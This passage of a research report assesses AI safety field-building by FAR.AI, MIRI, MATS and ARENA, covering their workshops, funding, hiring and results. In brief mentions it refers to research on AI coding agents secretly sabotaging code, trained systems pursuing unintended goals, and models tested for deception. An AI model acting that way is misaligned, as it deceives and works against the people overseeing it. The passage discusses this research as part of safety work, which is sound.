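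Two people separately told her to talk to the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer than she had and criticized her project as if he were reviewing a paper. Another researcher, whom she met over coffee, suggested they might work together after her fellowship. She wrote this within weeks of the workshop, too early to know whether they would. But she describes particular conversations that changed how she thought about her project, which few testimonials do. She doesn't say that any of the people who helped her worked at FAR.AI. FAR.AI helped her by bringing the right people together, which depended more on good judgement about whom to invite than on having a laboratory.

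The next workshop took place in Seoul on 6 July 2026, alongside the ICML conference. On FAR.AI's *Events* page, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, calls FAR.AI "easily the best convening body out there". The five testimonials on the page may all be sincere, but FAR.AI selected them, and three come from people with a closer connection to it. Bengio gave the keynote in New Orleans, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind was a featured speaker at a workshop in 2024, and James Fox works for Schmidt Sciences, one of FAR.AI's main funders.

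Return visits by busy people are better evidence that the workshops are worthwhile. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to regulate AI, spoke in New Orleans and again in London more than two years later. Senior researchers have many other invitations, so FAR.AI would soon have trouble filling a programme if they thought the workshops were a waste of time. This pushes the organizers to keep the workshops useful, though an events company that did no research would face the same pressure.

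### The office

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. The first members included FAR.AI, the research group AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers. Members get desks, meals, meeting rooms and a weekly seminar, which people elsewhere can watch online. FAR.AI later added a residency for teams starting new organizations.

FAR.AI's office, FAR.Labs, is much smaller than Constellation. It had 40 to 50 members in 2024 and cost $1.14 million to run, according to tax data reproduced by Siviq, a site about nonprofits' finances. That is roughly $23,000 to $29,000 per member, before subtracting any fees members paid. FAR.AI hopes that young organizations will learn from their neighbours there, but it hasn't reported how many started at FAR.Labs or what happened to them. Like Redwood at Constellation, FAR.AI works in the office it runs, so it has a reason to run it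 well.

### Policymakers and journalists

In 2025 FAR.AI began holding an annual conference in Washington called Technical Innovations for AI Policy. It organized the first with the think tanks RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security. More than 150 technical experts and policymakers attended, according to a press release that FAR.AI reprints in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. They discussed export controls on chips, the security of data centres, electricity supply and national defence. The speakers included Congressman Bill Foster, who has proposed a law that would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling.

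FAR.AI's experiments have little to do with export controls or power plants, so its partners probably supplied much of the expertise. Its researchers have more to offer when officials need to know whether a safety test is sound. In London, Stephen Casper of MIT showed how machine-learning researchers can give this kind of help by making vague terms in legislation measurable.

Speakers at the Washington conference also warned that only 1,000 days were left to set up effective AI governance, a period that would end in early 2028. FAR.AI repeated the number in its press release without giving any basis for it. If doing research made FAR.AI more careful in its outreach, it should have caught a claim like this.

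In November 2025 FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism held a one-day workshop in Washington, "AGI Impacts & Governance", to introduce journalists to AI experts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Unlike many researchers at an Alignment Workshop, most journalists don't know the literature well enough to spot a weak argument, so they depend more on the organizers to choose good speakers and include some who disagree. They can still phone a sceptic afterwards. FAR.AI has not published a list of resulting articles, which would have been an easy way to show the workshop's effect.

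In September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, FAR.AI hosted an event in New York on how terrorists might use AI, including to radicalize people. Kellin Pelrine, who leads FAR.AI's technical work on frontier safety, had reported in London that AI persuasion doesn't automatically favour the truth. This research may have been one reason for the event, though FAR.AI has not said so.

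FAR.AI is still expanding its policy programme. It plans to hold its first European policy conference in Brussels in February 2027, six months after the EU AI Office gains powers to enforce the AI Act.

### What came of the events

The clearest result of any FAR.AI event is a position paper setting out the principles of what it calls Guaranteed Safe AI. The paper came from an April 2024 meeting where FAR.AI brought together scientists who wanted quantitative guarantees of safety, meaning calculated limits on how likely an AI system is to cause harm. Bengio had spoken about such guarantees in New Orleans four months earlier, and Guaranteed Safe AI was a topic at FAR.AI's next Alignment Workshop, in Vienna that July.

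The subject also fitted FAR.AI's own research. In 2023 it was already asking how to guarantee that systems would withstand attacks when safety was at stake. This is the best example of its plan working as intended, because a question from its research came up at successive events and then in a joint paper. But the connection may be partly a coincidence, since FAR.AI says the scientists had "independently converged" on the approach before the workshop. They might well have written a similar paper without it.

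FAR.AI also helped run the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023, for leading scientists from several countries. Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The participants published a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations. Getting prominent scientists from rival countries to agree on a text is an achievement, but it is hard to tell whether the statement changed any government's plans.

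Other events mostly helped other organizations' research. FAR.AI lists two conferences on AI control, which became Redwood's main focus. In May 2026 it held a workshop with CAIS on ways to verify what AI developers are doing, partly hoping to start collaborations, though it named none in its announcement. FAR.AI has been hiring researchers throughout these years and probably met at least one of them at a workshop, but it has not published figures on this.

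FAR.AI's grants are just as hard to connect to its events. According to the tax data, it gave $1.46 million in 2024 for "research studies", all to what appears to be a single, unnamed organization in Europe. Readers can't tell whether FAR.AI met the researchers at a workshop or they were working on an idea from its laboratory.

### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team lists "FAR.AI's events", rather than FAR.AI as a whole, among the projects it has funded. This suggests that the team evaluates the events separately from the research. The grants partly support this interpretation.

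The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, first supported FAR.AI through its AI risk programme, as Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022) shows. In 2024 it moved its funding for the office and events to its capacity-building programme. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) describes a grant for FAR.Futures, which covers FAR.AI's events and outreach. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) describes a much larger grant a year later.

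| Date | Purpose | Amount | Funder's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | General support | $625,000 | AI risk |
| 2023 | FAR.Labs | $280,000 | AI risk |
| 2023 | New Orleans workshop | $166,500 | AI risk |
| April 2024 | FAR.Labs, for three years | $1.7 million | Capacity-building |
| April 2024 | Events and outreach, for two years | $1.8 million | Capacity-building |
| April 2024 | General support, for three years | $2.16 million | Capacity-building |
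| April 2025 | Events and outreach, for two years | $6.65 million | Capacity-building |

The New Orleans grant came to about $1,100 per participant, though it may not have covered the full cost. The 2025 grant for events was 3.7 times the size of the previous one and came halfway through that grant's two-year term. The funder was therefore evidently pleased with the events, but it has not published its reasons for the grant.

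The general support in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) also came from the capacity-building programme, but FAR.AI could spend it on research. The AI-risk programme gave FAR.AI another $2.4 million in 2024 for projects by independent researchers whom Ethan Perez would mentor. That money paid for research, but supporting and mentoring independent researchers also builds the field.

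According to its tax filing for 2024, FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on research, $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on grants to others and $1.14 million on the office. Research made up 39 percent of this programme spending and the other three categories, all field-building, made up 61 percent, although the research figure includes some help for outside researchers. The events cost about twice the annual amount of the 2024 events grant, so FAR.AI must have paid for much of them with other money.

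FAR.AI's plan to get its research adopted creates a possible conflict of interest. It wants to publicly rank companies' models by safety, charge some of the same companies for advice, and have their staff speak at its workshops. It limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10 percent of its revenue and says it will not sign agreements that bar it from commenting on publicly available models. Its earned income in 2024 was about $429,000, less than 2 percent of revenue, so consulting fees were probably not much of a temptation. Wanting to keep well-known speakers could also influence it, and a limit on revenue would not prevent that.

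### What the research does for the events

FAR.AI's research has a visible but modest influence on the content of its workshops. Gleave's talk in New Orleans divided safety research into oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance, and the workshop's sessions had nearly the same headings. In London he used research on how robustness changes with model size, which FAR.AI had been studying since 2023. But the programmes changed mainly because outside speakers brought new results. An organizer without a research lab could have invited the same speakers if it knew whom to ask.

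The most important thing research contributes may be knowing whom to invite. FAR.AI says its workshops draw on its knowledge of machine learning and the people in it, which is plausible, since Gleave has a doctorate and publishes in the field. The application form also covers research questions that a working researcher is best able to judge. But it isn't clear whether researchers read the forms, so FAR.AI only partly passes the selection check.

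FAR.AI wants to double its research staff, find collaborators and persuade companies to adopt its methods, and it can meet the people it needs for all three at its own workshops. It would lose out if the wrong people came. The planned fellowships would be a stricter test, because its researchers would work with the fellows for longer and could decide whether to hire them.

There is no sign that FAR.AI has ended an event because of a research finding. Its public lists include at least three one-off events in 2024, six in 2025 and seven in the first nine months of 2026. It had planned to expand the Alignment Workshops from two a year to three, but the next one it lists after London and Seoul is in San Francisco in April 2027. It hasn't explained the gap, which could be due to scheduling.

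FAR.AI may also have had less reason to stop anything than Redwood had to stop REMIX. Like the Constellation office, an Alignment Workshop doesn't depend on any one research method. If a method fails, the organizers can give the time to another speaker. This makes the workshops safer from mistakes by FAR.AI's own researchers, but also means those researchers could change their minds completely without much effect on the programme.

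FAR.AI breaks down its spending by activity better than Redwood or CAIS. A donor can see what it spent on research, events, grants and the office, and can support the events or the office alone. Comparing events is harder because the accounts group workshops for researchers with meetings for policymakers. FAR.AI also reports its costs much more fully than its results. It could ask participants a year later whether they had started a project with someone they met, and ask rejected applicants the same question.

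## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to public communication

Changes of mind about research have repeatedly changed the purpose of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whereas FAR.AI's researchers could abandon their main ideas without much effect on its workshops. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. When he examined that assumption, he decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on alignment instead.

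Its priorities have changed several times since then. The periods below mostly follow the history that MIRI (2024) gave in a strategy update.

| Years | Main priority | How MIRI reached other people |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with better reasoning and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) | Annual conferences called the Singularity Summits |
| 2013–2016 | Mathematical research on alignment | Small research workshops |
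| 2017–2020 | New research that needed more programmers | Recruiting workshops, internships and a summer programme |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans | Essays and debates about how hard alignment is |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | Articles, interviews, talks with officials and a book |

### Workshops for mathematicians

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's retreat from public outreach to 2013. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would leave most of that work to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and focus more on its own technical research.

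MIRI did much of this research at workshops. A one-week experiment with four researchers in November 2012 had gone well, so it held several more the next year. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshops were meant to find researchers it should hire, introduce others to its research agenda, and make progress on open problems. Yudkowsky wanted to keep this work separate from recruiting for a wider movement. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he proposed leaving as much community growth as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques.

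The workshops produced research. After one in December 2013, MIRI released *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), several of them based on results from that July and November. One report addressed a problem for AI systems that rely on mathematical proof to decide what to trust. A consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so such a system can't easily justify trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Benja Fallenstein described an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent.

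The workshops also helped MIRI find staff. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 participants at a three-day workshop in November 2016, most of whom had attended earlier ones. Six already worked at MIRI. Two of the others, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, were MIRI researchers by 2018. MIRI had seen them do the work it was hiring for, although they may have joined anyway.

### Workshops for programmers

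In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research that involved building software and set out to hire about ten researchers and engineers in two years. It had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but now thought it could use good programmers from many backgrounds.

To find them, MIRI and CFAR began running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) in 2018. Participants spent four or five days, all expenses paid, in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast. CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) describes the curriculum as roughly half reasoning techniques and half material on alignment, including ideas from researchers outside MIRI.

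MIRI (2018) described the workshops as "targeted at potential future hires". Buck Shlegeris, then a MIRI researcher and recruiter who later designed Redwood's bootcamps, invited only people he thought would probably meet MIRI's technical standard. There were eight workshops in 2018. One participant from that year joined MIRI full-time, four became interns and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019).

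By December 2019, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research anywhere, and thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of those cases. There had been 16 workshops of about 15 people each, so about one job or internship for every 20 places. CFAR admitted that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. There was better evidence that the workshops helped MIRI hire. It had added eight research staff in two years, and MIRI (2019) said its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS.

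Being a participant and a job candidate at once was sometimes uncomfortable. Arthur, a programmer from France, wrote about this in *AIRCS Workshop How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. One exercise encouraged him to talk openly about his feelings while MIRI was considering him for an internship. MIRI turned him down a few days after the workshop. Shlegeris disagreed with Arthur's description of the exercise, but acknowledged that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Shlegeris had suspected beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety, and the workshop confirmed it. The workshop helped MIRI assess candidates, but it also gave participants who wanted a job good reason not to disagree with the organizers.

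MIRI and CFAR also ran a summer programme for mathematicians. In 2018 it received more than 170 applications for 30 places, and participants finished by writing up their own analyses. The 2019 programme lasted about two weeks and included several days of research with MIRI staff, according to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019).

Perhaps the best example of training improving MIRI's research is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper Evan Hubinger began during an internship, working with three outside researchers and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. It examines how a trained system might come to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Garrabrant considered it as important an explanation of the difficulties of alignment as *Embedded Agency*, the main introduction to MIRI's mathematical work. MIRI later hired Hubinger, and he began mentoring newcomers.

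### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He said MIRI was aiming "simply and only" at research progress, not at influence or field-building. He considered outreach valuable but thought most people motivated by AI safety were already doing some form of it.

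MIRI's goal was what Soares called deconfusion, learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A ten-year-old who asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and mathematicians have developed concepts that resolve the confusion. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

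Soares worried that clearer concepts might also help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. Probability theory, however, helped people invent machine learning systems that can recognize a cat in a photograph, even though it can't do that by itself. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

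MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided certain thoughts if they might have to publish them, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Soares expected most outsiders to get little from half-finished ideas. He acknowledged that secrecy would have substantial drawbacks. Fewer outsiders would offer feedback, donors would find it harder to judge the work, and MIRI would have fewer chances to try out new collaborators. He hoped that recruiting through workshops and internships would make up for some of those lost chances, so secrecy made this part of MIRI's field-building more important.

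MIRI's secrecy also ended a useful public test of its research. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas of its mathematical work in 2018. When he graded the published results, they fell short in three areas and matched his prediction in two. MIRI warned that the grades didn't reflect its overall progress, because more of the work had stayed private than he expected. It then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't tell in advance what it would publish.

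### The research falls short

In most of the new work, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training AI systems, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI feared that this method produces systems too opaque to align, and wanted a method that would be transparent from the start.

In a May 2019 review of 2018, MIRI called that year's progress "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. By December 2019, Soares was disappointed by the pace but expected more exciting results reasonably soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was too hard.

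Several researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or moved on to new experiments. The older mathematical research continued on a small scale. MIRI had spent about $17 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020, but it is unclear how much of this went to the new research. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to investigate why it failed.

Soares deserves credit for admitting this publicly while MIRI still had money. Its largest donor alone had given $4.38 million that year, and few outsiders could have contradicted a more optimistic report. But the admission also shows how much donors had to rely on MIRI's own judgement.

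### Policy comes first

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and explaining why it thought the situation was so bad. It also helped set up an office for other safety organizations, such as Redwood.

In October 2023, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive. The following January he announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it secure. If governments weren't ready to do that, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later.

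MIRI gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. Second, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

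Lisa Thiergart, who worked on MIRI's research, disagreed with the decision, and MIRI published her objection in a footnote to the announcement. She supported some short-term work on policy and communication, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experiments and technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and AI companies, because she considered such work scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public.

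In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, MIRI called public communication and policy change its new top priority. The next month, MIRI (2024) said its communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. By December it had a technical governance team and a new communications team, and was doing much less alignment research, according to a member of the communications team. At the end of the year, MIRI had enough money in reserve for about two more years (MIRI, 2024).

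In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, so it reached many people who would not have read a technical report. But sales don't show how many readers agreed with it or whether any government acted differently as a result.

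MIRI still offers training. For early 2026, its governance team offered an eight-week, full-time, paid fellowship for research on the technical side of AI governance. The fellowship is more like the old summer programme than the book, but fellows study how to control AI development rather than how to align AI systems.

### Did the research govern the message?

MIRI's research arguably influenced its outreach more than research did at any other organization in this report. Redwood lost confidence in interpretability but still went ahead with REMIX. After MIRI's main research project failed, MIRI eventually changed its whole purpose, even though it lost researchers and much of its identity as a technical institute by doing so. An organization concerned mainly with its own survival could have started another research project and asked donors to fund it.

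But the failure was only part of the reason for the new strategy, which came three years after Soares's admission. The favourable public reaction in 2023 also influenced the decision. MIRI was already pessimistic about other groups' approaches in 2020, and said that its own failure had not changed this. Soares had made the book's main argument in 2018, when he pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet they ended up with other goals and invented birth control. He feared that training an AI system to pursue a goal could likewise produce one with a different goal. So the research seems to have affected the amount of MIRI's outreach more than its content.

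One reader of the 2024 strategy doubted that the failure justified so much pessimism. He guessed that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest that the search relied on. When everyone shares the same mistake, progress can look impossible and then come quickly once someone corrects it. This is a good argument for funding people with different ideas, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough will come before companies build dangerous systems.

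Other critics worried about what would happen if MIRI were wrong. One argued that if researchers appeared to make progress on alignment within a few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility, having staked its reputation on the problem being too hard, that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress were illusory, because most people couldn't tell the difference. A MIRI staff member replied that honesty required the organization to say what it believed. He added that he would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if he thought researchers would solve alignment in time.

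His reply describes the evidence that should change MIRI's mind. That evidence could come from any laboratory, and people can understand experiments they didn't run. Still, an organization with fewer alignment researchers has fewer employees who can recognize a real advance and argue for it internally. MIRI's governance researchers could find that a halt would be impossible to enforce, which should change its policy proposals, but they are less likely to discover that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

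When Malo Bourgon (2024) posted *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on a forum for effective altruists, some readers praised MIRI for its humility in putting policy ahead of its own research. Another reader asked why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong and not in peer-reviewed journals if it wanted to convince a wider audience. Someone replied that academic publishing is far too slow for a fast-moving debate. A critic answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time to publish them. Peer review would have made MIRI answer experts it had not chosen, though those experts might have been wrong about such an unusual question.

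Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from doing technical research. That would shrink the field MIRI had spent years trying to build. No published data show whether this has happened.

### The five checks before and after 2024

| Check | Before the change of strategy | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Mathematicians worked on MIRI's current problems; AIRCS could not openly teach its private results | The central argument predates the change; governance research could improve the policy proposals |
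| Selection | Researchers helped choose participants | Anyone can read the articles and the book |
| Use | MIRI hired many of its researchers from its workshops and internships | Most readers will never work with MIRI, though some governance fellows might |
| Stopping | MIRI gave up its main research project, but there is no clear case of it closing a course for research reasons | No known case |
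| Separate accounts | It published the cost of some programmes but not of AIRCS | Separate teams should make costs easier to report |

It is unclear whether MIRI decided to stop running AIRCS workshops. The last ones took place in early 2020, just before the pandemic and months before MIRI announced that the research had failed. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, it had no plans for more as of 2023. The pandemic explains the interruption. The failed research may explain why the workshops never resumed, since MIRI no longer needed so many programmers, but MIRI has not said so.

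MIRI's old workshops did well on the use check. They avoided the meta trap because MIRI recruited people for work that was ready to be done, and its own researchers suffered if it chose badly. Its public communication lacks this safeguard, because MIRI's staff don't have to work with readers who come away from the book with a mistaken idea of how AI works.

MIRI reported spending about $170,000 on internships and $54,000 on retraining grants in 2018, but gave no total for its AIRCS workshops. Open Philanthropy then granted MIRI $2.65 million over two years to cover research, the summer programme, workshops and internships together (Open Philanthropy, 2019). A donor who liked the workshops but doubted the secret research had no obvious way to fund the workshops alone.

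## MATS and ARENA: training without an in-house research agenda

Redwood's and MIRI's researchers taught people they hoped to work with later. If in-house research keeps training good, programmes without it should offer worse training. The best-known such programmes are MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator). MATS pairs junior researchers, now called fellows, with experienced ones for about three months. ARENA is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires.

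### Have they started doing research?

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for between six months and two years. Residents will earn between $155,000 and $285,000, and some will hold two-year posts as staff researchers. But residents will pursue their own research agendas and keep ownership of their ideas. None will start before early 2027, so the Residency did not affect the results below.

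Most of the people MATS lists on its website work in operations or as research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their projects. Many have doctorates, though often in other fields such as neuroscience or physics. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills that safety organizations need. The interviews could help MATS design its training, but they were research on the job market, not on AI safety itself.

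ARENA seems to have no research agenda either. Its participants finish the course with short research projects, but they choose the topics and often continue the work elsewhere.

### How MATS borrows researchers

MATS chooses mentors first and then lets them choose fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes how this worked for a cohort of 63. It gives the number of mentors as 20 in the summary and 23 later on. MATS's executives asked how much each prospective mentor's research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, and what trusted experts thought of it. The executives also considered how their choices would affect the whole field, which had only about 500 technical researchers. If most mentors had worked on one topic, MATS could have unintentionally tilted the field towards it.

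For a later cohort of about 80, MATS asked outside advisers to rate prospective mentors out of ten, and used the ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor could take. In neglected areas, it paid particular attention to specialists. MATS's staff can therefore run a good programme in a subject they don't know well, as long as they know whose opinion to trust. They may still rely too much on reputation, since in the same round they accepted one late applicant for being very prominent in the field.

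In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied to MATS, which accepted 15 percent. Some mentors took a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3 percent. Most mentors gave applicants difficult questions or tasks. Neel Nanda put 30 people through a month of remote training and kept ten. An outside company tested some applicants' programming, and 40 percent of the accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. Mentors rejected some people with perfect scores, so they were looking for more than programming ability.

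MATS says a central review now comes before mentors' own evaluations, so mentors may see fewer of the applicants. According to an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection process, about 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 got offers. These figures need some caution because the analysis isn't on MATS's own site. If the analysis is right, mentors still choose whom to accept, but only from applicants who have passed the central review.

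Once the programme starts, fellows can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Winter 2026* page. That is a minimum of ten hours over ten weeks, although many mentors give more. Research managers track progress between meetings. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor said this help had saved four hours of productive time and valued it at $3,000.

Because its mentors come from many organizations, MATS can offer more supervision than one small laboratory could. It had about three fellows per mentor that winter. MATS (2025) reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, or fewer than two fellows per mentor. For REMIX the ratio would have been between two and five at best.

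Some of these mentors also work at the organizations that combine research with field-building. In summer 2025 Shlegeris supervised a fellow building a more realistic test of whether an AI coding agent could secretly sabotage the code it writes. Shlegeris needs such tests for Redwood's work on AI control, so he had as much reason to supervise the project well as if it had been done at Redwood.

The arrangement takes up mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of them said another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. Their employers absorb much of this lost time, which doesn't appear in MATS's budget. But without MATS, some mentors would have mentored for another programme, possibly Constellation's Astra Fellowship, instead of doing research.

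### Can MATS correct its mistakes?

In winter 2023–24, just over half of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability research. MATS decided this was too much and planned to support a wider range of work, including AI governance. A reader of its retrospective worried that MATS was adapting too slowly to the field's growing interest in policy, and so might attract too many people who wanted to join large AI companies.

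MATS did shift away from interpretability. Its list of posters for summer 2025 has 11 under interpretability, fewer than a fifth of the total, and 21 under oversight and control. These categories don't exactly match the earlier ones, but the difference is large. Redwood had turned away from interpretability about two years earlier because of its own experiments, so in-house research may have helped it react faster. But Redwood had built REMIX around interpretability and couldn't easily keep the programme without it, whereas MATS can drop a subject by choosing different mentors.

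MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. It is not known to have ended a programme because of a research finding, but it has less need to, since it can reconsider every mentor for each cohort.

One critic thinks MATS's main problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher or even tries to do the work they teach, which he argues makes the programme much harder to steer. He also thinks the fellows have become worse, and claimed that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. If he is right, relying on mentors' judgement hasn't been enough.

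MATS disagreed, and one of its leaders said that mentors' ratings, programming scores and job placements had all improved, and that MATS had accepted only 4.3 percent of applicants in summer 2025, down from 33 percent in summer 2022. The lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that participants got better, because a programme that becomes prestigious will attract many weak applicants as well as strong ones. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought quality had fallen slightly, although the earlier cohort also had more very weak participants. He had met a few people in 2025 who didn't seem to care about existential risk, but he thought most cared a great deal.

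The two sides partly disagree about what makes a good fellow. MATS accepts that more and more of its mentors mainly want people who can carry out experiments, and considers this an advantage. A mentor with a project to finish has more reason to choose such a person than someone who might later show that the project was a mistake. Fellows are under similar pressure because a finished paper helps them get a job. One mentor, however, deliberately chose people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. A research organization can also recruit too narrowly for its current projects, but if it hires its trainees, it will have to work with them after those projects end.

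The hiring managers MATS interviewed said that three months was often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. MATS partly addresses this by letting some fellows continue for longer.

### What happened to the fellows

After the winter 2023–24 programme, 36 fellows continued their research for four more months. MATS reports that 75 percent, which would be 27 people, published their results, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. In its summary, MATS says that 57 percent of those who published, or about 15 people, had work accepted at a conference. But later in the same report, it says that about 57 percent of the whole group, or about 21 people, published a peer-reviewed paper. Either would be a good result for junior researchers, but these fellows were not typical, because they had needed their mentors' endorsement, outside funding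 and a strong research plan to continue.

Their careers had started less smoothly. Only 18 of the 36 answered a follow-up about five months later, and three of those 18 had no job. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then joined one.

MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers with 7,400 citations when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. By August 2026 it counted over 630 researchers and more than 215 papers with 17,000 citations. That is about one paper for every three people, though many recent fellows have not had time to publish. These totals don't show how many of the papers the mentors would have written anyway with other collaborators.

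MATS also says about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though it explains in a recruitment notice that the figure covers only people who graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, but it makes the figure a poor guide to the newest and largest cohorts. Many alumni were also already in the field. Up to 37 percent of the winter 2023–24 fellows expected they would otherwise have spent that winter on alignment research, with or without a mentor.

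MATS clearly made a large difference for a few people. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. He developed Apollo's research agenda and met some of its first members at MATS. He has since returned as a mentor, and one of his fellows now works for MATS as a research manager.

Training can also do harm if it sends people into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone at MATS has claimed that eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, without giving the numbers behind the ratio. A 2024 alumni survey had suggested about 56 to one, but that figure apparently rested on a single person in capabilities work. In a later correction, MATS listed three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. One of the three was helping startups that aim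 to make AI safer, so it is unclear what counts as capabilities work.

Even with eight people in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS would do more harm than good if each person in capabilities did over eight times as much damage as each person in safety prevented. The MATS source says this is very unlikely, because safety has so few researchers that each new one matters far more than a new capabilities researcher. Critics of the large AI companies would dispute the count, because they think some of what those companies call safety research also helps them build more powerful systems.

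### ARENA, a Redwood course without Redwood

ARENA took much of its original course from Redwood's MLAB. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, describe the second round, which ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. They combined MLAB with a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and revised the result using feedback from their first participants. Neither of them was revising the material for Redwood.

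They had three goals and measured them mainly with a survey at the end of the course, which 16 people answered.

| Goal | Evidence | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Teach machine-learning skills for alignment research | Ratings and final projects | Median score for well-structured material: 9 out of 10 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning, 5 for training large models |
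| Help people start careers in alignment | Survey, job offers and a planned follow-up | 13 strongly agreed that they had made valuable connections; OpenAI hired one participant |
| Help people form their own views of alignment research | Questions about how their views had changed | No score, since there was no correct answer to compare with |

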